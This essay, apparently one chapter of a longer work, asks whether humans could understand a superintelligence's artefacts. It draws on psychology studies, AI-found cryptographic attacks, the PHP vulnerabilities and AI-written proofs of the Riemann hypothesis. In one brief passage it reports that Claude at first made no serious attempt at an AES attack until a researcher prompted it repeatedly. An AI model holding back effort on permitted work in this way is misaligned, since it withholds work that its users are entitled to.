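In 1978 Michelene Chi compared children of about ten who were good at chess with adults who were not. The adults remembered more digits, as expected, but the children remembered more of the pieces on a chessboard. The children's knowledge of chess more than made up for their smaller memory capacity.

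The language of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people, has no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) found that Pirahã adults could match a row of objects one for one while they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. Their brains are as mature as other adults' brains, but they grew up without the counting words that most four-year-olds elsewhere know.

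Language and a few more years of growth may also be of little use without a teacher. In *An Illusion of Self-Sufficiency for Learning About Artifacts in Scaffolded Learners*, Richardson, Sheskin and Keil (2021) gave children a toy that carves letters into crayons. To use it, a child has to cap both ends of a crayon, clamp it in place, close the lid, turn on the power and trace a stencil with an arm that moves the carving needle. The researchers told 43 children what the toy did and encouraged those who gave up quickly, but gave no other help. None of the 23 five- and six-year-olds or the 20 nine- and ten-year-olds worked out how to use it.

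The researchers explain why exploring such a device often fails. Someone who accidentally presses the button on a torch sees the light at once. Someone exploring a telephone can discover what a button does, but the phone makes a call only after a valid sequence of digits, and the early digits do nothing on their own. The more steps a device requires before anything useful happens, the less likely a person is to discover all of them alone. The researchers add that adults without help would also fail to work out many modern artefacts.

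A baby's lack of language is the disadvantage least likely to carry over to adults dealing with a superintelligence, because adults can already ask for explanations. A superintelligence might have an ability as far beyond language as language is beyond babbling, but the comparison with a baby gives no reason to expect one.

A superintelligence would know more than human adults, perhaps far more, but people can learn what others know if they have enough time. It would also have greater mental capacity, and in this respect an adult is worse off than a baby, because an adult's memory and attention will not improve with growth as a baby's do. Adults would have to rely on paper, computers and colleagues, and the main views disagree about how much these could help.

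### Engineers with a device from the future

The eleventh-century household couldn't make sense of an air conditioner because it lacked knowledge. Campbell, the editor who later turned down Vinge's story, described a similar problem for experts in *No Copying Allowed* (1948), where engineers receive a device from a few decades in their future. They too lack only what its makers will have learned.

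Suppose a leading electronics laboratory had received a present-day phone in 1948. Bell Laboratories announced the transistor that year, so the engineers might have had some idea of what to look for. But the phone's processor contains billions of transistors, most of them far too small to see with an ordinary microscope. They depend on tiny traces of other elements in the silicon, which chemists of the time would have struggled to measure. Even with a complete map of the chip, the engineers would not have known how to manufacture it or what its programs were doing.

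But nothing about their brains would have prevented them from learning. Jack Kilby was a young engineer in 1948, and ten years later he built the first working integrated circuit, a distant ancestor of that processor.

Campbell's case makes one part of the rattle argument more believable. If a superintelligence were a few decades ahead in science, experts might examine its products and learn almost nothing, even if it were no cleverer than Kilby. But, as with the air conditioner, their failure would not show that humans could never understand them.

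### How well adults understand their own things

The adult in Nimja's comparison also understands everyday objects better than most adults. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they can explain how things work in much more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated their understanding of 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

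Participants' ratings of themselves fell over the course of the studies, by about half a standard deviation in two of them. Discover's *The Brain Has a Blind Spot for 'Unknown Unknowns'* quotes the researchers' report that many participants showed "genuine surprise and new humility". People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately.

Ylikoski lists four causes that Keil suggested. People may confuse what they can see in an object with what they know about it. They may know what a car's brakes do and assume they also know how the brakes work. They often have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would look like. They also rarely have to give one, so they rarely find out they can't. Everyday speech may add to the confusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless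 speaker who asks "How does this work?" That person wants instructions for using the speaker, not an account of radio waves.

But a fall in ratings doesn't directly measure ignorance. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell both for the device they had explained and for devices they hadn't. In later experiments, people who had tried to explain one thing also claimed to know less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Trying to explain a zip may make people more modest in general, as well as showing them what they don't know about zips.

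In *The science of cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested knowledge more directly by giving people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asking them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. They also had to pick the correct version of each from four pictures. She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair the bicycle. The most common was a chain around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

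| Group | People | At least one drawing error | At least one wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts who could look at a real bicycle | 58 | 16% | 12% |

Nearly all the non-experts had learned to ride. The second group did worse than the first despite the hint. Lawson mostly attributes this to the second group's larger share of women, who made more errors than men in her experiments. The last row partly supports Nimja, because people did much better with the object in front of them. But they could have copied the chain's position without knowing what the chain was for.

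Experts can be unsure about a familiar object too. In *From the archives*, a reprint of a much older article, Jones (2006) calls the published theory of why bicycles stay upright sketchy and mostly untested. He built bicycles without some of the features that might explain their stability. One had an extra front wheel that spun backwards to cancel the gyroscopic effect of the ordinary one, and he could still ride it easily.

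These findings make the understanding claim easier to believe, at least if the machine is compared with individual people. It would not have to be very clever to understand a zip better than most people who use one. The findings also show that adults, like the baby, already live among things they can use but can't explain.

### Knowledge that nobody has alone

Societies manage because different people understand different parts. Keil points out that most cognitive scientists who use brain scanners have only a modest understanding of how the signals become results. A molecular biologist may depend on experts in X-ray crystallography, bioinformatics and organic chemistry, who in turn depend on other experts. Even in their own subjects, scientists often have gaps in their explanations and rely on rough outlines.

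An adult who can't explain a phone can find people who understand its screen, its battery or its software, and learn a good deal from each. But a superintelligence might be the only expert on some parts of what it makes. Ylikoski notes that scientists already have to judge specialists in other fields partly by reputation, because they aren't competent to assess the work themselves. Other specialists usually can assess that work, but for a superintelligence's product there might be none. The product would be unintelligible to humans only if it had parts that nobody could learn to follow, or if no group could work out how its parts fit together.

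People might also wrongly believe they had learned. After Richardson and colleagues guided another group of children through using the crayon carver, 70% of the children said they could have learned to use it without help. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that easy answers from search engines and AI may similarly lead adults to mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. A better test of understanding would be to change part of the product and ask people to predict what the changed product will do.

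### The missing premise

A defender of the comparison could reply that adults are like a baby who stays six months old forever. That baby would never understand the rattle, no matter who explained it. But it would also never learn to talk or acquire other people's knowledge. Adults can do both, so the baby's failure doesn't show that limited capacity alone would stop them from understanding.

The argument still works for first encounters. A mind can use a thing without knowing how it works or that anyone made it, and even experts can be baffled by a device whose makers know much more than they do. People would probably be in that position with many of a superintelligence's products. The claim that people could never understand some important products needs a further premise, that these products depend on an ability adults lack and could never make up for, however much time, teaching and equipment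 they had. The comparison with a baby doesn't support this premise, because babies grow up and come to understand things that once baffled them.

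## Do machines see more in human artefacts than their makers do?

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would understand human artefacts far better than people do, but AI systems already examine such artefacts, including some that experts designed and thought they understood. The expert-designed ones are a better test than household objects, because a machine could understand a bicycle better than most people do and still know less about it than a bicycle engineer.

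### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website really comes from its claimed source. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature methods now in use. In 2023 they entered it in a competition for new methods run by NIST, the US standards institute. The competition began with 40 candidates, and in May 2026 HAWK was one of nine that reached the third round. The designs are public so that other cryptographers can try to break them, and HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

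On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the model read the published research, ran calculations and sent each other messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. Their supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

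The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics, and HAWK would need keys twice as large to be as secure against it as its designers intended. But full-sized HAWK is still impractical to break. Straznickas and Weis (2026) estimate that breaking the smaller of the two proposed versions would take about 2^108 steps instead of 2^150, or about four trillion times less work. On a much weaker version, which the designers had provided as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, and the attack runs in a few hours.

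HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition the day after the announcement. Anthropic had told them about the attack privately in June. On the HAWK website, they explain that simple repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make the method uncompetitive. They clearly understood the attack well enough to work out what it meant for their design.

People had also come close to finding Claude's attack themselves. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had already opened up this line of attack, though their work did not affect HAWK's security. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that Daniël van Gent now thinks only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, but that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step.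 The article adds that a person reached similar results later that week, though this is weaker evidence if that person had already seen Claude's attack.

Ducas and Van Gent may be inclined to see the gap as small, but other cryptographers largely agree with them. Saarinen writes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) that the HAWK team already knew most of the attack's ingredients well. According to the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and came from a much more thorough use of known tools.

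Seeing how familiar facts fit together is a large part of understanding, as a defender of the understanding claim could point out, and the machine did find something important about HAWK that its designers had missed. But the designers could understand it once somebody showed them, so the case is better evidence of deeper search than of an understanding people can't share.

Machines also helped to expose a mistake in a human attack on HAWK. In June 2026 four researchers proposed an attack that would have been far more damaging than Claude's if four untested assumptions were true. Saarinen spent two days using AI models to turn the proposal into a program, with perhaps a few hundred prompts. The program succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of HAWK but in none of 51 when he doubled the size, and he traced the failure to one of the assumptions. Cong Ling, one of the four researchers,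 later wrote that AI had outpaced his group both in attacking HAWK and in finding the error. In this case, though, a human expert chose each step.

### When following takes longer than finding

Anthropic's announcement described an attack that Claude found on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The standard version that Claude studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how secure the full cipher is. Claude's attack works on seven rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, though still completely impractical.

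The model took about a week to find this attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. This was partly because they were not experts in cryptography. Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough of the subject to check the claim and write the paper. The HAWK attack was easier to check, because anyone can run it on the weak version and see whether it recovers the key, without following the mathematics.

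The AES attack also took much more effort than an adult needs to see how a rattle works. At first the model made no serious attempt, on the grounds that so many people had already studied AES. A researcher had to prompt it several times to look for something new, and it produced about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) before it finished. The result is therefore not an early example of understanding an artefact at a glance, though it doesn't refute Nimja, because Mythos is not a superintelligence.

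Anthropic's models have since examined existing cryptographic standards. In December, The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reported that Claude had found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them, but that both standards remain secure against it.

### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Security researchers using AI-assisted audits found two critical flaws in how it handles memory and errors. The flaws affected every version released since 2012, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes OpenAI's description of the flaws as "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory".

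PHP's developers had partly noticed the problem. In 2024 human experts spent almost two months auditing the code. They found 27 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, Mihail Kirov, one of the auditors, recalls reporting two problems in the same part of the code and classifying one as a crash.

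The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer noticed the first signs of one of the October flaws while fixing one of the audit's findings. The developers suspected an attacker might be able to use it, but they knew of no concrete way and had more obvious problems to fix. On 11 August 2026 OpenAI and the security firm Calif independently reported the same underlying cause, and the firm Wiz reported it later that month. These reports showed how serious the flaw was. The machines therefore helped people see the importance of something they had already partly noticed.

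The developers understood the flaw once they had seen it, but it was not easy to fix. Nearly every request to a PHP website uses the affected code, and some of the possible repairs would have broken existing programs or required changes to many extensions that other people maintain. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November patches for seven more critical flaws included one that corrected an incomplete October fix. So the developers had not yet understood all of the flaw's consequences when they wrote the October fixes.

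Reports of flaws are also often wrong. Between the start of July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The Foundation says AI-assisted research has greatly increased the number of reports, though it doesn't say how many of the bad ones came from AI.

Finding flaws is a limited test of understanding, because an attacker needs to find only one of the weaknesses a designer has to prevent. HAWK's designers knew why they had built it as they did, and had knowingly taken a risk to make it more efficient. PHP's developers knew which programs a repair might break. Knowing such things is part of understanding an artefact, but a machine can find a serious flaw without knowing them.

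### Telling a person's sex from a photograph of the eye

Machines can also find information that experts have missed in pictures they have looked at for decades. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye specialists did not know that these photographs revealed a person's sex and could only have guessed.

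The result seemed a good example of a machine detecting something that people couldn't, although a retina isn't an artefact and nobody designed the photographs to record a patient's sex.

Five years later, Parsa Delavari and colleagues tried to find out what such a network was using and teach it to people. They trained their own network, studied images highlighting what had influenced its answers, and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine of these showed up in a separate set of photographs, and five of the nine in another. In the men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer on average, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was also darker.

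The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, the doctors had done no better than chance or than 31 people without their training. Afterwards they did much better. They may have learned only part of what the network detected, since it could have used more than these five features. Still, they learned to see something that only a machine had detected before. The researchers had to find the features by making guesses and testing them, without an explanation from the network.

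The network could sort the photographs, but it had no information about what blood vessels are for, so it would also be misleading to say that it understood the retina better than the doctors did.

### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Nimja's adult works out how a rattle was made by examining it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how well the methods neuroscientists use on brains do something similar for an object whose design is already known. They applied these methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a simple 1970s chip that powered early home computers and games consoles.

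The chip had 3,510 transistors, and the researchers could record what each one was doing while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then removed the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study patients with damage to part of the brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors did general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that only that game needed at the time, so it would be a mistake to call any of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

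Other methods gave similarly confusing results. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the picture, although they had no special role in producing it. One analysis found patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signals for reading and writing memory, but the researchers could recognise them only because they already knew how the chip worked. None of the methods revealed how the chip's designers had organised it into parts that store numbers, do arithmetic and carry out instructions.

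The researchers had far better data than any neuroscientist has about a brain, so collecting more would probably not have helped. They needed the right ideas about what the parts might be for. Enthusiasts had already reconstructed the chip's wiring from photographs, and engineers can explain how it works, so the failure came from the methods, not from a limit of human understanding. But it suggests that a powerful pattern-finder could study an artefact in perfect detail without understanding it.

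A superintelligence would presumably have much better ideas about design, and could also read everything people have written about their chips. Today's AI systems have already learned from much of that writing, so if one of them explained the 6502 correctly, it might be recalling the manual rather than working out the design from the chip itself.

### What would support the full claim

A fairer test would use artefacts that the machine had never read about and whose makers were available to take part. An independent group would choose the questions, so the machine couldn't succeed by finding one flaw of its own choice. The group might ask what would happen if someone changed a particular part, why the makers rejected an alternative, and how they manufactured the artefact. The makers would need similar computers and a similar budget, since $100,000 would also pay for several months of an expert's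 time.

If machines regularly outperformed the makers of artefacts as different as an engine, a tax law and a song, that would be strong evidence that machines understood human artefacts more deeply than people do. The results would have to include failures, because companies are more likely to publish a successful attack than a month-long search that found nothing.

Even that would not show whether people could learn what the machines had learned. Saarinen thinks that in cryptography they may sometimes be unable to, because some of the proofs people will need to defend against AI attacks may be "basically beyond human comprehension". That is a prediction, but AI systems have now written enough proofs for mathematicians to start checking whether people can understand them.

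## Can mathematicians follow proofs written by AI?

Proofs are the most direct test so far of the unintelligibility claim, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. People who can't follow how a new machine works may wonder whether its maker's reasoning was sound, but a checked proof removes that doubt. In 2026 AI systems proved hundreds of results that mathematicians had been unable to prove, including the most famous open problem in mathematics. Experts followed some of these proofs within days or weeks, but by early December nobody had followed the proof of the most famous problem all the way through.

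### What the Riemann hypothesis says

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied how prime numbers thin out among larger numbers. He used the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*^(−*s*)), for each prime *p*. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part ½.

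The zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is too high by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error there can't exceed about 1.1 million, and that in general it grows only slightly faster than the square root of the limit you count up to. Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". A generalised version of the hypothesis covers related functions that help to count particular kinds of primes, such as those ending in 7.

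### A proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved both versions. He posted a four-page note rather than a paper, along with about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the note. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, with a related result by OpenAI, and ends on 16 November. He thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

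The note describes one of Claude's ideas, which adapts a method from the 1960s. Sergei Stepanov used the method to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis, one about the number of points on certain curves. He constructed a function that is zero many times over at each of these points. The function can have only a limited number of zeros, so if each point uses up many of them, there can't be many points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Claude therefore proposed imitating the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain would have about √*X* links.

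The note didn't help the experts much. One told Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* that it "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

Alpöge had said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and would be too unreadable to post. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted three days later that this figure was a joke and the real length was 60,000 pages. He had decided that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, said of the result, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), an essay on how AI is changing mathematicians' work, quotes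 his remark.

### How people know it is correct

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof that an AI has written. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches them to the checks that followed:

1. *Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?* People had settled this before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's public library.
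2. *Does the code compile?* All 175,187 files did.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and separate programs confirmed that nobody had changed a definition to make the statement easier.
4. *Does it depend on a bug?* Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted the proof, and so did kernels that other programmers had written independently.

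The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of the independent kernels finished checking the proof in under 28 minutes. Computers checked every step, whereas in the original four-colour proof they did only the long calculations.

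People still need to read the statement of the theorem to be sure that the computer has checked the right thing. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two short files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 files support it.

A human-written manuscript that came out the same day was much easier to read but turned out to be wrong. Alessandro Masullo had spent more than a decade on the 940-page attempted proof of the generalised hypothesis, without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it a year earlier than planned because of Alpöge's announcement. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their AI agents then translated the manuscript into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that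 the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. As it stands, the manuscript doesn't prove anything about the hypothesis, although some of its other ideas may be useful.

A reader who could follow most of Masullo's pages might have wrongly believed that they proved the hypothesis. Someone who ran the Lean checker on Alpöge's version would have learned that it was correct without learning why.

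### Making the proof shorter

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems that was far shorter than the earlier 17 million lines. It came in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition passed every check the next day.

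Others have tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a 265-page guide to the original with the help of three AI systems, and later a 45-page outline of the shorter version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which lists the steps it does not verify.

The original has 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 47,000 hours, or about 24 years for someone working eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

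| Text | Length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 17 million lines | 24 years |
| Alpöge's unpublished written version | 60,000 pages | 24 years |
| Readable edition of the shorter Lean proof | 300,000 lines | 104 days |
| Masullo's manuscript | 940 pages | 94 days |
| Rubinstein's guide (incomplete) | 265 pages | 27 days |
| Compact edition of the shorter Lean proof | 76,000 lines | 26 days |
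| Adriazola's account (incomplete) | 73 pages | 7 days |

The real times could easily be several times longer or shorter, because some lines of Lean are trivial while others apply a theorem that takes a graduate student a year to learn. But the change in length is so large that the exact reading speed hardly matters. Within five days, the estimated reading time for a complete proof fell from 24 years to a few months or less. Nearly all of the original length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude produced the proof, not from the theorem itself.

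Even 60,000 pages would not be entirely out of line with the length of proofs people have written. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, fills well over 10,000 journal pages by many authors. Reading it at ten pages a day would take at least four years.

A shorter proof can also be harder to understand. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one because it includes explanations for human readers, which the kernel (the part of the software that checks the proof) doesn't use.

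### What people understand so far

Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links each one to the Lean code. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. The hardest part puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. In some stretches of numbers, from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), the sums never exceed *x*^(1/2 + 9*ε*) at any point *x*. Here *ε* can be as small as one likes, so the limit is only a little above √*x*, and there are such stretches arbitrarily far out.
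2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, it would push the sums above this limit in some of those stretches. So there is no such zero.
3. The zeros in question come in pairs, placed symmetrically on either side of the line where the real part is ½. So there are none to the left of the line either, and they must all be on it.

The atlas calls the last two steps well understood. A computer has also checked them separately, taking the limit in the first step as given. People lack an explanation of why the sums obey the limit. Rubinstein's guide has the same gap. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements and doesn't prove any of them outright.

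Number theorists are in a much better position than the eleventh-century household with its sketch of an air conditioner. Even if they don't understand the difficult step, they know what it achieves, what would follow if it failed, and which existing theories it uses.

The explanations may also fail to match the proofs that the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, in a paper summarised by Torres, examine a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI had released in both written and Lean form. They argue that the two versions don't correspond, so checking the Lean version doesn't show whether the written argument is correct. Alpöge avoided this problem by not writing anything for people to read, but anyone who learns the proof from an AI-written guide has to make sure that the guide describes the argument the computer checked.

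Many mathematicians want to understand AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hundreds crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Three days later, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still described mathematicians as trying to make sense of the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

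### AI proofs that people have followed

The unread proof is not typical of the year's best-known results. On 6 October OpenAI released 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the zeros of the zeta function lie at least some fixed distance to the left of the line where the real part is 1. Mathematicians had long failed to prove this version too, and most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from it.

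Number theorists understood an AI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis within two weeks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof contained no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected any proof to need some. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and another reader, Maksym Radziwiłł, had an advantage in following the proof because they had pioneered some of its techniques, but they had not seen how to combine these with the others.

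Computer scientists understood a second result about as quickly. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of *n* yes-or-no values satisfies a list of simple conditions. Trying every choice takes about 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst cases, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a method whose exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Simplifying a proof usually requires understanding much of it, though AI may have helped some of these researchers.

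Aaronson reports a third case in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). He and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that if a polynomial of low degree has values between 0 and 1 and varies noticeably with its yes-or-no inputs, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. The conjecture implies that an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one on most combinations of inputs by repeatedly reading whichever input matters most. It needs more readings than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more. A system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in November, on the third day of a run. Human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it.

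These three results attracted attention because they were important, so they may not be representative. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a more controlled test, the First Proof project. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never put online. Experts then judged four AI systems' answers for correctness and quality of writing. On seven problems, they considered at least one system's solution nearly flawless or in need of only minor revisions. The experts must have followed those solutions well enough to judge them. But people had already solved all ten problems, which would tend to exclude anything only a machine could think of.

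There are many other AI proofs that nobody has tried to read. Tao notes that a website for problems posed by Paul Erdős has dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of them probably correct. No expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of these, and some submitters have said they aren't qualified to do it themselves. We can't learn from such proofs whether an expert who tried to follow them would succeed.

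### Is a correct proof enough?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should do more than establish that a theorem is true. For most of history, someone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and could pass them on to others. A reader could check the proof without relying on anyone's word. Formal proofs make every inference explicit, so a machine can check them even if nobody grasps the ideas.

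Their point about relying on someone's word is weaker than their point about ideas, because a sceptic can run an independent check, as with the four-colour proof, and so has to trust a computer but not Alpöge or Claude. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues that earlier computer proofs had already made mathematics more like the natural sciences, which accept well-designed experiments as well as theoretical arguments.

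But running a checker doesn't give anyone an idea they can use elsewhere. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that proving theorems is not the main purpose of mathematics, and that the concepts that organise discoveries matter more than the proofs that confirm them. Its example is the theorem that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Niels Henrik Abel's original proof, but Évariste Galois's way of thinking about such equations changed the whole of algebra.

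"Empty triumph" still seems too strong. Hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis are now proven, whether or not mathematicians know why it is true. They can use it much as people used aspirin before Vane explained how it works. De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing, but a proof can gain it later.

Tao's account allows for this, because he divides work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working the result into the standard theory of the subject, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers the last stage the most valuable and the slowest. The Riemann proof was found and verified in about six weeks, but the work of explaining it clearly has barely begun.

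In August, three months before Alpöge's announcement, Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He thinks AI writes grammatical prose but often spends pages on trivial points and hurries past the interesting ones. More polish could even make things worse, because a perfectly smooth proof can be "easy to read and hard to learn from". When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that show readers where to slow down.

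Some institutions have begun to treat understanding a proof as separate from having one. Quanta Magazine reports that Hexagon, a new website for sharing mathematical papers, requires contributors to say how much of a paper they understand and how much of it an AI wrote.

### A gap between minds, or too little explanation?

Much of the evidence suggests that the Riemann proof is unread mainly because nobody made it readable. Alpöge didn't try to, because he expected others to simplify it greatly, and within five days some of his colleagues had. The same people have explained AI-written mathematics before. In August Anthropic described a smaller result on the zeros of the zeta function, which Claude had found while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman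 then examined the work to understand how it related to earlier research.

The mathematics used in the proof is also familiar to experts. On a first look, Tao thought the proof drew on much of the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and the study of symmetry, and on modern arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it used most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Cognitive closure would require a concept that humans can't form, and nobody has pointed to one in the proof.

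But Nuccio's remark also describes a real advantage that Claude had, since it could draw on fifty years of number theory in every branch at once and no one person has mastered all of that. Even the mathematician who guided Claude couldn't explain the result in a way his colleagues understood. This is a gap in breadth and speed, like the ones in the middle view, and it is already large enough that the best human specialists need a while to catch up.

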